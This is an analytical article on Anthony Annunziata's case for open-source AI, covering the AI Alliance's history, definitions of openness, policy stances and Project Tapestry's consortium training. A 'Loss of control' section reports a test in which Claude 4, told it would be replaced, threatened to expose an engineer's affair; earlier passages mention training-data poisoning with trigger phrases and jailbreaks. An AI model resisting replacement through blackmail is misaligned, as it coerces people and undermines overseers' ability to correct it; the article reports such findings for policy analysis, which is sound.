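# Anthony Annunziata's advocacy of open-source AI through IBM and the AI Alliance

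## Annunziata, IBM and the AI Alliance

Anthony Annunziata is a physicist and technology executive who directs open innovation in AI at IBM. He also chairs the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and research bodies that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023. He argues that openly developed AI, whose models and tools outsiders can download, examine and change, is more capable and accountable than AI that a few companies keep to themselves, and no more dangerous. He has made this case mostly in talks, press statements and slides, including a set of slides from 2024. The Alliance and other people at IBM have published longer texts on the same themes, but these do not necessarily represent his views.

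According to his speaker profile for the AI Conference, *Anthony Annunziata*, he took a doctorate in applied physics at Yale, began his career researching superconductors and spintronics (electronics that uses the spin of electrons as well as their charge), and holds 105 patents. At IBM he founded the quantum computing business, then led product and engineering for a platform that combined AI with high-performance computing for scientific work. His current job covers IBM's open-source AI software, its open data and models, and its relations with outside developers. According to the same profile, he led the creation of the Alliance and rebuilt IBM's product strategy around open technologies. Speakers or their employers usually supply such profiles, so this one may overstate his role. But it does show that he treats openness as a product strategy as well as a principle.

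### Weights, and how open a model can be

A language model is a mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers in that function, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. The largest models have a trillion or more weights. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model without asking its developer. They can also train it further on their own data, or train away behaviour the developer put in, such as refusals to help with dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the weights once copies are in circulation.

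The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers. Customers send requests to a service, and the developer can monitor, filter and charge for them, or cut a customer off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may keep the training data and training code private and may attach conditions to use. A fully open model also includes the training data and code, so outsiders can check what went into it and, with enough computing power, train it again. Few developers release all of this. A Swiss public consortium did so for a national model it trained on public supercomputers, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

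People disagree about where on this scale the label "open source" begins, and the Alliance has taken a side.

### Two definitions of an open-source model

The Alliance started without a definition of openness. In *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate* (Lazzaro, 2023), Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of AI research at IBM, said he did not want to claim the Alliance had a point of view yet. He said a working group would look at different grades of openness.

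The AI Alliance later adopted a working definition under which an open-source model should let a person with a technical background use, study, modify and share it. To meet this definition, the developer normally has to release the trained weights, the source code of the architecture (the code that runs the model), a permissive licence covering both, and documentation known as a model card. The Alliance also encourages developers to publish data sets, training code and intermediate versions of the model, but it classes these as "open science" and does not require them.

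The Open Source Initiative, which has defined open-source software for nearly three decades, requires more than the release of weights. It released version 1.0 of its AI definition on 28 October 2024 after two years of work, according to BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024). *The Open Source AI Definition* counts weights as open source only if the developer also provides the code used to derive them and "data information", which need not include the training data itself. The Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written while the definition was still a draft, defines the term as enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to recreate a substantially equivalent system from the same or similar data.

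Llama, the family of models that Meta began releasing in 2023, falls between the two.

| | AI Alliance baseline | Open Source Initiative | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Required | Required | Published |
| Code that runs the model | Required | Required | Published |
| Code that trained the model | Encouraged | Required | Not published |
| Training data | Encouraged | Detailed description required | Neither data nor full description |
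| Licence | Permissive | Any use, no permission needed | Conditions on use |

The Alliance puts Llama first in its list of open-source models, ahead of IBM's own Granite family, although Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's standard. Companies can adapt Llama's weights to their own documents or language, and many have. The Alliance counts over a billion downloads and tens of thousands of variants. But outsiders cannot look up whether the questions in a benchmark were already in the training data, whether the model learned from private or copyrighted text, or where a particular bias came from. The Alliance's baseline is therefore enough to support Annunziata's case for adaptation and reuse, but it gives much weaker support to his case for accountability, because much of what an auditor would want to see is in the training data.

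Llama doesn't fit well even with the Alliance's own wording. A permissive software licence imposes very few conditions, while Meta's Llama licences ban a list of uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Researchers had complained about this before the Alliance existed. One paper from the summer of 2023 called Meta's open-source claim for Llama 2 "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest", as Lazzaro noted in her report on the launch.

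The Alliance replies that a single strict definition could reduce developers' incentive to release anything and, if regulators wrote it into law, might leave a few large companies owning the most advanced technology. The complaint about strictness has some merit. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative wants, so the definition excludes nearly everything that people call open in practice. The argument about incentives looks weaker after October 2026, when Meta released a very large model and called it "open-weight", apparently without needing the more prestigious label.

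Others criticize the definition for the opposite reason, that it does not require developers to release their training data. BigDATAwire called this a gap that someone will eventually have to fill. The Open Source Initiative replies in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that requiring full access would confine open-source AI to the tiny niche of systems trainable on open data alone, while closed developers went on training on everything else. Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and Bloomberg's engineers endorsed the compromise, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) argued that the definition is valuable mainly because it states clearly what is *not* open source. Llama and most of its rivals do not meet the definition, and "open-weight" is the accurate term for them.

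### The Alliance from 2023 to 2026

IBM and Meta announced the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with about 50 founding members and collaborators. These included chip makers (AMD, Intel), other technology companies (Oracle, Dell, Sony, Hugging Face, Stability AI), public science bodies (CERN, NASA, the US National Science Foundation), a hospital group and about two dozen universities and institutes. The Alliance promised safety benchmarks and tools, open models in many languages and for the sciences, software for a wider range of AI chips, training for students, and material for policymakers.

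The companies with the strongest models at the time did not join. PYMNTS's *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the absent companies. Axios' *Open source AI fights back* (2023) interpreted the launch as a challenge to the makers of closed models, and noted that the Alliance did not yet have a governing board and was relying on another organisation's guidance for keeping open models away from bad actors.

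Membership grew to 117 organisations by September 2024, more than 140 in 23 countries by that December, more than 180 by June 2025 and 205 by the middle of 2026. These are the Alliance's own counts, and they are a better sign of support than of active commitment, because joining the main community is free, although the Alliance expects each member to contribute time, talent or assets to at least one project or working group. At the end of its first year the Alliance reported more than 1,200 people in its working groups and 93 "core and affiliated" projects. The project total also needs caution, because the affiliated projects include tools that members had built for themselves, such as Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, which both screen a model's inputs and outputs.

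Members jointly released SemiKong, a model trained with expert data from semiconductor manufacturing, and began a catalogue of data sets with documented origins and clear licences. One of the Alliance's first two working groups dealt with policy advocacy. In 2024 the Alliance opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. It objected in general to laws that hold the developer of a model responsible for what others later build with it, a position that suits companies that give models away.

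In June 2025 the Alliance split itself into two legal bodies, both non-profit. One is a research and education lab with the status of a charity, a 501(c)(3) in the US tax code. The other is a trade association, a 501(c)(6), for standards and advocacy. The association charges dues, and the AI Alliance tells prospective members that the money funds policy work and that the share spent on lobbying is not tax-deductible. (Project Tapestry, the Alliance's plan for organisations to train a shared model together, recruits its partners separately.)

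The AI Alliance (2025) named Annunziata and an unnamed Meta representative as founding co-chairs of both boards. They sat on the charity's board with people from the data company BrightQuery, the web archive Common Crawl, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. They sat on the association's board with Christopher Nguyen of the start-up Aitomatic and Sean Hughes of the software company ServiceNow. Both boards expected to add members.

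A year later, in the summer of 2026, the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page listed Annunziata as the charity's sole chairman and showed no representative from Meta or ETH Zurich. Nguyen and Yann LeCun had moved to the charity's board. LeCun, the neural-network pioneer who left Meta to co-found the start-up AMI Labs, was also the Alliance's chief science advisor. Annunziata was the only person listed on the association's board, though in April 2026 the AI Alliance had still described Hughes as a founding member of that board.

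According to the Alliance's website, the body that lobbies for open-source AI has a single director, who works for IBM. The website may be out of date, and a steering committee drawn from 20 member organisations advised on projects when the two bodies began. Even so, an Alliance policy statement from 2026 is weaker evidence of a broad consensus than one from 2024, when Meta shared the lead.

The AI Alliance is also separate from the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026 with Microsoft, IBM and Dell to build open tools for cyber defence (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*).

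### Meta's part

Meta never promised the Alliance that it would keep publishing its models. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said in the launch statement that shared tools and knowledge would help everyone "whether models are shared openly or not". After Llama fell behind its rivals, Meta hired a new research team, and in April 2026 it released a new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model.

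Meta partly returned to open releases that summer. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that runs on a personal computer. This was its first open release in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On the same day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a long essay warning against leaving control of advanced AI to a few companies or governments (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). His argument is close to Annunziata's.

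The larger step followed on 15 October, when Meta published the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because of the open release, and that the model had met the thresholds of the company's own risk framework. Meta had yet to publish the full evaluation report. Riley (2026) describes the licence's limits in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Developers may adapt the model or build it into their software for free, but they must display a label and may not use it for military purposes or critical infrastructure. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its annual gross revenue passes $20 million. These restrictions alone put the model outside the Open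 Source Initiative's definition, whatever Meta discloses about the training data.

Meta again publishes strong models, but it decides case by case, after its own tests and on its own terms. It did not mention the Alliance when it announced Muse Spark Open. Meta gave the Alliance its best-known model, but it has no board seat and no longer visibly helps to run the organization. It may still be a member, since most members have no seat.

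### What IBM stands to gain

IBM has a commercial interest in open models. It gives its Granite models away under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, and earns money from software for running and supervising models, support contracts, consulting, and a legal indemnity that protects paying customers against claims that a Granite model infringes someone else's intellectual property. Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary that was also a founding member of the Alliance, built its business in a similar way on the free operating system Linux.

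Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, has explained the reasoning. SiliconANGLE's *Arvind Krishna AMA at IBM Think 2026* (2026) reports that he expects models to overtake one another until they become interchangeable, while value moves to the platform that governs and connects them. If he is right, model makers will be unable to charge much for their models, and customers will spend the savings on the kind of products IBM sells. Good free models would speed this up. IBM also sells services to organisations that want to keep their data and AI systems under their own control, and models they can run themselves suit these customers. The Alliance's stated purpose has moved in the same direction, from open science and the needs of society in 2023 to speeding up the deployment of AI agents in business on its 2026 leadership page.

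None of this settles whether Annunziata is right. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and profit from the opposite conclusion, so dismissing interested parties would leave hardly anyone in the debate. His interest is a reason to give his unsupported claims little weight and to look for evidence from outside IBM and the Alliance. It may also explain his emphasis, since IBM's business needs open models that are good enough for company work, which is a more modest requirement than public release of the most powerful models' weights.

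## His case that open AI is safer and more trustworthy

In *Open Source AI*, his slides for a September 2024 conference talk, Annunziata listed five early predictions about open-source AI and gave a short verdict on each.

| Early prediction | His verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Open-source AI will be less capable than proprietary systems | No |
| Open-source AI is dangerous and closed models are safe | No |
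| Open models will set off broad innovation, as open-source software did | Yes |
| Businesses will prefer open-source AI | Many do |
| Businesses will wait for technology, law and policy to settle before adopting it | No |

Annunziata's answer on danger is the most relevant to safety, but it is a weaker claim than it seems. He answered "No" to the prediction that open AI is dangerous and closed AI is safe, which is false if either part is false. One dangerous closed model would be enough to justify his answer. Someone who thinks that all powerful models are dangerous, and open ones more so, could also answer "No". To show that open AI is no more dangerous than closed AI, Annunziata would need to compare the two, which he did not do in the slides.

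He listed the same sources under all five predictions. Judging by their titles, most are surveys of how businesses adopt AI, from firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, EY and IBM itself. The list also includes Meta's announcement of Llama 3.1, about 1,900 IBM customer engagements and feedback from Alliance members. Such material can show whether companies use and like open models, but not whether publishing a model's weights makes a cyberattack more likely, because a company choosing software for its own use has no way of knowing that.

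Later in the same slides, he named evaluation as one of three key challenges for open-source AI. By this he meant testing and monitoring systems whose outputs vary from run to run, "especially for safety". If people can't yet test these systems well, the evidence doesn't justify a flat "No" on danger.

He has been more careful about adoption. When he was a guest on IBM's podcast *Mixture of Experts* (2025) in June 2025, the host quoted a Linux Foundation finding that 89% of organisations use some open source in their AI systems and 63% use an open model. Annunziata replied that the first figure was of course high because it counts ordinary tools such as Linux, and that some companies would probably use open and proprietary models side by side, according to the transcript in Learning Library's *NY Tech Week*.

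He gave no reasoning for his verdict on danger in the slides. The Alliance and his colleagues at IBM have supplied most of it.

### Scrutiny by outsiders

The Alliance made its fullest safety argument in September 2024, in comments to NIST, the US standards agency, on a draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful models. Anyone can inspect the inside of an open model for weaknesses that might stay hidden in a closed one. Researchers can also apply some of what they learn from open models to closed ones. The Alliance argued that open models become more reliable and safer for everyone as more people test and refine them.

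Sarah Amos of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, made a similar case on the podcast with Annunziata. People who rely on a closed developer's own safety measures are "taking them at their word", she said, whereas with an open model "the whole world is a tester". She acknowledged that people have used open models for harmful purposes, and that closed developers could get some of the same benefits by inviting outsiders to test their models.

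Annunziata's account of openness is more practical. In October 2024 he gave an interview to Hackaday's *FLOSS Weekly* podcast about the Alliance and the difficulty of defining open source for large models. On the 2025 podcast he said that a common definition would come eventually, and that people should meanwhile concentrate on why openness matters: it lets users understand, improve and adapt a model, and use it as they see fit.

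Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, applied the argument to the most powerful models after Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Open Source, After Mythos*, Thomas (2026) accepted that the instinct to restrict such a model is understandable. But he argued that closed development becomes harder to defend once other systems depend on a technology, because no single company can foresee every failure or hostile use. He wrote that security then improves "more often through scrutiny than through concealment", as it has with open-source software. He also warned against a situation in which only a few companies understand such models.

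Access to a model's weights helps researchers, who can run as many tests as their hardware allows, measure what happens inside the model, and retrain it to see what it can do when it no longer refuses requests. Customers of a closed service can rarely do the same.

The comparison with software is weaker, though. A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can usually point to the faulty lines and rewrite them, but a model's weights have no such lines. The AI Alliance made this point itself in its comments to NIST, writing that models learn from data and so "there is no program code" linking inputs to outputs. A tester may discover that a model gives dangerous help but not know what to change.

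Most Linux users install a security patch because it protects them, but someone who downloaded a model to write malware has no reason to replace it with a safer version. Outside scrutiny therefore does much more to help people who want their model to be safe than to stop people who don't.

Thomas did not ask Anthropic to publish Mythos's weights. Giving outside researchers deep, supervised access could achieve much of what he wants, including having more people who can inspect and challenge the strongest models. His essay is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't show that everyone should be able to download the model.

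### Knowing what a model learned from

David Cox, who is responsible for AI models at IBM Research, wrote in *Open Source Wins* that China, the US and Europe don't trust one another's models. He argued that open development solves this problem because everyone knows what the training data were and how the developer got them. That matters because an attacker can poison a model by planting examples in its training data that make it misbehave, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears.

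Publishing training data lets auditors inspect it, which they can't do when a developer hides it, but "solves" is too strong. Training sets can contain billions of documents, and a few planted ones are easy to miss. A published data set also doesn't prove that the developer used that data and nothing else. To check, someone would have to train the model again, which few can afford for a large one.

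Cox's argument supports fully open models, not those whose developers publish only the weights. He complained about "so-called open models" whose makers disclosed nothing about their training data and capped the revenue users could earn. He named no company, but the complaint about training data also fits Llama, which the Alliance counts as open source.

Annunziata has also connected openness with trust, though there is little record of what he said. TechRadar's *Knowledge and community* reported on a briefing he gave at IBM's Zurich laboratory in December 2024. The journalist paraphrased him as hoping that open models such as Granite would help companies that worry about governance, privacy and trust. The article also said, without attributing the claim to him, that access to training data would make poisoning and jailbreaking visible. The claim is wrong about jailbreaks, which are requests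 worded to get around a model's safeguards. They happen when someone uses the model, so the training data won't reveal them.

The Alliance's main project in this area is its catalogue of data sets, the Open Trusted Data Initiative. The Alliance scores the data sets for trust, using a standard description of where the data came from, how they were processed and what they are useful for. It published a draft of the standard in April 2025. On the podcast that June, Annunziata said he would like organisations to be able to choose between training sets screened to different levels. He said this was hard because the data are at least as large as the internet and include huge machine-generated sets. The catalogue can help developers choose data, but users can't learn from it what went into a model if the maker doesn't disclose that.

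Cox reported that IBM came first in Stanford's transparency index with a score of 95%, 23 points ahead of the runner-up. Companies earn points by publishing information about subjects such as data, computing power, risks and the steps they take to reduce those risks. A company could therefore earn a high score for honestly documenting a dangerous model. IBM's result is good evidence that outsiders can find out how it builds Granite, but not that Granite is harder to misuse than other models.

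### Keeping data in the user's hands

Mary-Anne Hartley, who directs a laboratory for global health and humanitarian technology, joined the Zurich briefing from a hospital in Kenya. She said that open models let organisations like hers keep control while saving lives, and that for her laboratory the greatest risk might be not using AI at all. She compared the remaining risks to those of a new drug, which doctors weigh against its benefits. Annunziata similarly said on the podcast that start-ups in Africa building for mobile phones can't depend on a large model hosted elsewhere.

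The best-supported part of the case concerns running models locally. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to a supplier, and the supplier can't withdraw the model or change it without warning. The hospital needs only the weights and a suitable licence, so the developer doesn't have to publish the training data.

TechRadar also reported that with an open model "data can be unlearned" and patient records removed. This is easy if the records sit in a separate database that the model draws on. If the hospital has trained the model on them, their influence is spread through the weights, and the sure way to remove it is to retrain an earlier version without them. A hospital that holds the weights can do this, but retraining is expensive.

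Local control protects the hospital and its patients, but it doesn't protect other people from someone who runs the same model with bad intentions and gains the same freedom from supervision.

### Shared safety tools

The Alliance also argues that many contributors can build better safety tools than one company can. In late 2024 Spisak, Greco and colleagues published a survey of its members, based on 110 responses. On average, respondents rated their concern about safety in their applications at about 8 out of 10, mainly for legal and regulatory reasons. Two thirds had not come across a use that was too risky to deploy. Respondents didn't trust the existing safety benchmarks, and their top request was for better ones, followed by automated red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and better filters.

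About half the respondents worked at large companies, which made up only 19% of the membership, so the survey may not represent the Alliance as a whole. Their most common applications were chatbots, coding assistants and summaries. The paper says the finding on risky uses runs "counter to many narratives", but the companies were judging their own products and were not asked what a criminal could do with the same models. Respondents used OpenAI's closed GPT models about as widely as Llama, and those two topped the list.

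Spisak and colleagues listed dozens of open safety tools, but noted that safety had received less attention than releasing new models. Some are filters, like Llama Guard. Garak, a testing program, tries to make a model leak data, invent facts or break its own rules. CyberSecEval 3 tests how well a model can help with attacks such as targeted phishing. The AI Alliance has added an introductory guide to trust and safety, software for running evaluations, and methods for testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

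Annunziata's 2024 slides described another method, InstructLab, in which volunteers contribute knowledge and examples of tasks. A "teacher" model turns these into millions of questions and answers, a "critic" model removes wrong answers and prohibited content, and a "student" model trains on the rest. This lets outsiders add to a model's skills without retraining it from scratch.

These tools are useful to a bank or hospital that wants to avoid accidents. But whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to turn the filters on, and someone planning a crime will leave them off. Most of the tools also don't depend on open weights. Researchers have run CyberSecEval on OpenAI's closed models, and an open filter can screen a closed model's answers. The usefulness of these tools is therefore a good reason to share safety software but only a weak reason to publish the weights of powerful models.

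### Regulating uses instead of models

IBM and the Alliance want laws to regulate how people use AI, not the release of models. IBM's Policy Lab took this position in a post by Joshua New when the Alliance launched in December 2023. In the post, which Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* quotes, New opposed licences for AI developers and rules on "technology rather than its application". The Alliance takes a similar view in its principles, holding that open innovation should not carry disproportionate regulatory burdens and that developers, deployers and users share responsibility for safety.

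The Alliance told NIST that summarising a restaurant's lunch menu and summarising threats from a terrorist organisation are the same technical task, but an error matters far more in the second. The business that deploys a model knows what the model is for, so the Alliance thinks that business is often better placed than the developer to reduce the risk. This argument makes sense for mistakes by known, law-abiding businesses, but it works less well when someone secretly downloads a model to attack a power grid, because there is no responsible deployer to reduce the risk.

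On deliberate misuse, the Alliance relies on marginal risk, the risk a new technology adds beyond that of existing ones. If a search engine already gives instructions for making a poison, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Marginal risk is a fair test, but the result depends on the model, and the Alliance gave NIST no measurements.

The AI Alliance objected in particular to NIST's advice that developers should be able to monitor a model's use and withdraw access to it, which developers of open models cannot do. It acknowledged that these developers "cannot control how others may choose to use or modify their work", and that they may have to learn about misuse from news reports and social media. It proposed that they test for misuse and train the model to behave safely before release, then collect reports of problems and reward people who find flaws. The Alliance later said that NIST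 had adopted many of its recommendations in a second draft.

California's SB 1047 would have placed more of the responsibility on developers. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, and it would have required their developers to set up safety governance before training. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that the Alliance objected in an open letter to making developers partly responsible for models they no longer controlled. Opponents feared that Meta and others would stop releasing models, leaving start-ups with nothing to build on.

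Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, promised to change it so that developers would not be liable for open models that others had substantially retrained and would not need to be able to shut those models down. An adviser to Wiener said the bill covered only catastrophic abilities, such as helping to create biological weapons. The AI Alliance still wanted a veto. It said in a later statement that the bill would chill innovation, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people more dependent on proprietary systems, but it did not explain why the changes were insufficient. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up an expert group to propose something better, according to *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*.

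The Alliance's main objection could support either side. If developers can't control a model after release, it may be unfair to blame them for everything that follows, but the time before release is also their last chance to prevent harm, which is a reason to demand more of them then. The Alliance agrees that developers should test for misuse before release, but it has not said what result, if any, should stop them from publishing.

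The AI Alliance's later positions were similar. In comments to the US government in March 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) asked federal agencies to favour open models where feasible. It also opposed export controls on them, arguing that controls would hurt American companies without stopping hostile states from building their own AI, but accepted that national security uses might need extra care. In May, its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked California's expert group to explain why existing laws were not enough and to recommend open-source development to address wider concerns about AI governance.

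The Alliance had also welcomed provisional federal advice from July 2024 that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it.

In July 2026, technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft asked policymakers to promote open-weight models to keep the US in the technological lead, according to Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). IBM is among the signatories of the letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which even OpenAI later signed. The letter argues that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe" because they can be breached, misused or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). This argument is close to Annunziata's 2024 verdict and has the same limitation, since the dangers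 of closed models don't show that open ones are safer.

### Loss of control

All of these policy arguments are mainly about people who misuse AI or deploy it carelessly. They barely cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. NIST's draft was about misuse, so the Alliance had no particular reason to discuss loss of control there, and it mentioned "unexpected emergent behavior" only as something for deployers to monitor. The Alliance's response on California's frontier models does not cover loss of control, and neither do the essays by Thomas and Cox.

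On the 2025 podcast, Annunziata briefly discussed a test that Anthropic had reported. In the test, Claude 4 learned that it was about to be replaced, found emails suggesting that the person involved was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. When the host asked whether people should worry, Annunziata said "a little bit," but not too much.

He explained that developers train models on human writing, which probably includes film scripts about machines that resist being shut down, so it isn't surprising that a model sometimes copies them. He was surprised it didn't happen more often and credited developers for that. He said models are statistical systems that predict the next piece of text, and that talk of having created a new form of life distracts from problems engineers can solve and test for.

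He may be right about where the behaviour comes from, but an AI agent with access to a company's email could still do harm by copying a film villain and sending a threat. The host raised a similar objection. Amos replied that she wasn't worried about it happening tomorrow, but that developers should test for it before agents gain access to more private data. She praised Anthropic for publishing the result. Its publication also shows that a closed developer can choose to reveal its own model's faults.

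When stricter control of training data came up, Annunziata supported it and pointed to the Alliance's data work. Better data might remove some of the stories that a model copies, but it would do less to prevent behaviour that a model learns because training rewarded it, such as pursuing a goal by whatever means work. A developer who found such a fault only after publishing the weights could not recall them.

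## Project Tapestry and the case for shared control of training

By 2026 Annunziata wanted more than the release of finished models. In the AI Alliance's paraphrase, he said at a meeting in IBM's New York offices that June that open-weight models aren't truly open because they typically hide their training data and the pipelines that process it. The Alliance's own definition is looser, since it lets developers keep the data private. His standard is closer to the Open Source Initiative's and would exclude Llama.

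Publishing the data would answer that complaint, but Annunziata's larger one was that developers were using "a very small fraction of the world's resources, especially data". People who download a model can adapt it, but they had no say in what it learned and they depend on its developer for the next version. He now wants many organisations to train a model together. His 2024 slides included a limited form of this in InstructLab, which let volunteers add knowledge to an existing model. Project Tapestry also offers contributors a share in governing the model.

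### The consortium

In April 2026, the AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry, an open-source platform on which companies, institutions and countries would train a shared base model without handing over their data, then build their own versions of it. The Alliance calls this sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or institution can run, adapt and control without depending on a foreign supplier. The goal, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), is a model that outperforms every other. The Alliance aims this high because people will keep using foreign models if the local one is much worse.

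Annunziata said at the launch that the Alliance was founded on the principle that open innovation can produce more capable, accountable and beneficial AI. He called Tapestry a step toward "making that principle real in infrastructure form", according to the AI Alliance.

Yann LeCun became the Alliance's chief science advisor at the same time, to guide Tapestry's scientific direction. He argues that AI is becoming infrastructure, that infrastructure tends to become open, and that no single lab can or should train the models everyone relies on. Single companies trained the strongest models of 2026, so it is easier to defend his claim that no single lab should do this than his claim that none can. LeCun also stated the complaint about open weights more sharply than Annunziata did: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

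The first planning workshop took place in Paris on 7 and 8 May. The AI Alliance (2026) counted roughly 30 participants, while Common Crawl (2026), which sent a researcher, counted around 50. Annunziata closed both days. He told the participants that their institutions already had a lot of data, computing power and talent, and that the difficulty was organising them. He then set out two lines of work, one to run training experiments and one to raise money and build a legal structure.

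In June, BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian developer of multilingual models, agreed to anchor India's part in the project and to help lead the work on distributed training. The AI Alliance called this a strong commitment in its announcement but did not specify how much computing power, data or money was involved.

The Alliance's non-profit research body will host Tapestry, though the body's application for tax-exempt status is still pending, according to the AI Alliance's website. Under the Alliance's plan, a board of representatives from the major contributors would govern the project. This would spread control beyond one company, but it could leave little say to countries with few chips, which are among those the project is most intended to help.

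### How the sites train one model

Wampler (2026), in *Consortium Training*, explains the method by comparison with phones that learn to recognise faces. Each phone trains a small model on its owner's photographs and sends back what changed in the model, while the photographs stay on the phone. Dean Wampler, an engineer at IBM and the Alliance, wants to do the same with a few dozen large computing centres:

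1. A central coordinator sends the current base model to every site.
2. Each site trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. The site sends back the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
4. The coordinator merges these differences into a new base model, sends it out, and the cycle repeats.

Participants can also tune their own copies to local languages, laws or business needs, and they keep those versions.

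Project Tapestry uses federated training, though its engineers prefer the term "consortium training". In a reference document from May, Project Tapestry (2026) calls ordinary federated learning a "wrong fit" because researchers designed it for very large numbers of small devices. It also acknowledges that the optimisation methods aren't new. Tapestry differs in who takes part, at what scale and under what rules.

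The simplest way to merge is a weighted average. Suppose one weight in the base model is 0.50. Site A trains on three times as much data as site B. At A the weight rises to 0.54, and at B it falls to 0.42. If each site counts in proportion to its data, the merged weight is

0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.42 = 0.51.

If the sites count equally, the weight is 0.48. It goes up under one rule and down under the other, even though each site's training is the same in both cases. A real merge repeats this for billions of weights, so whoever sets the shares strongly influences what the model becomes.

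Tapestry's engineers propose a more elaborate method in their reference document, in the style of DiLoCo, which researchers introduced in 2023 for training across distant computers. DiLoCo's coordinator averages the changes, then uses a second optimiser to decide how far to move in that direction, taking earlier rounds into account. *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, the notes to a small software prototype, adds two rules that let the coordinator reject low-quality contributions and cap the influence of any one participant. With a 60% cap on site A, the weight in the example would fall to 0.492.

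### Unequal hardware, merging and private data

At the New York meeting, Wampler named three difficulties, one of which is that sites have different hardware. A site with newer chips finishes processing its data sooner and must then either wait for the others or continue without their updates. Waiting leaves expensive machines idle, but continuing means the fast site gains little from the slow ones, which defeats the purpose of training together.

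Merging is also hard because sites that train separately for a long time can pull the same weights in opposite directions, as A and B did. Merging more often keeps the sites' weights closer together but sends more traffic over the network. Project Tapestry's *Base Model Training Work Group* still lists as open questions who decides how often to merge and how to weigh contributions without letting someone take control of the project.

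The third difficulty is that a model can memorise passages from its training data, such as a patient's record, and repeat them to a later user. Wampler described sites whose data legally cannot cross a border. If the model memorises those data, its weights can carry them across. Researchers have also reconstructed training examples from the updates that sites exchange after a single training step. Project Tapestry expects its own updates to leak less because each one blends hundreds or thousands of steps, but this isn't guaranteed, and the prototype's notes disclaim any formal privacy protection.

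One standard defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the model and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. The noise usually makes the model somewhat worse. Another defence is secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator see the sum of the updates but not each site's own. The project's privacy group is considering both. But Wampler also wants maintainers to review each site's update and reverse bad ones, which is hard if secure aggregation hides the individual updates.

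Ronnie Falcon of OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, proposed a different approach at the same meeting. He would leave the data with their owners and let a model query them when a user asks a question. OpenMined is building such a system for 70 news organisations in Indonesia. An owner can withdraw by refusing further queries, whereas a contributor to a merged model can't easily remove its data's influence from the weights. But this approach still needs a capable model to query the data, so it can't replace Tapestry entirely.

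### Milestone Zero

The Alliance completed its first test, Milestone Zero, on 1 September 2026. Four sites took part: BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, and two more in Sydney and Virginia. They trained and tuned shared models in two experiments, exchanging weights but not training data. The next stage is supposed to go from "two nodes to many", which suggests that only two sites merged their work in any one run.

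| What the project examined | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Merging less often | With the same total training, half as many merges left the result about a third worse |
| Unequal hardware | The Indian site finished first and merged only a couple of updates from the Australian one |
| Lost connections | Each site carried on training from the last update it had |
| Cultural tuning | Answers to values surveys changed, but behaviour in open-ended use did not change significantly |

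The AI Alliance's summary of these findings omits the size of the models, the amount of data and the measure on which one result was a third worse. It also reports no baseline. The two most important baselines would be a model that one site trained alone, which would show whether a site gains anything by joining, and a model trained on all the data in one place, which would show how much performance a site gives up by keeping its data local. Without them, Milestone Zero shows that the software can train across borders and survive a lost connection, but not that the shared model performs well.

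The result on merging is awkward for the project because the design relies on infrequent merges, which suit ordinary internet connections and should leak less private data. If quality falls quickly when sites merge less often, the engineers will have to give up some of those advantages. One small test isn't enough to establish how quickly quality falls, and a better optimiser might reduce the loss.

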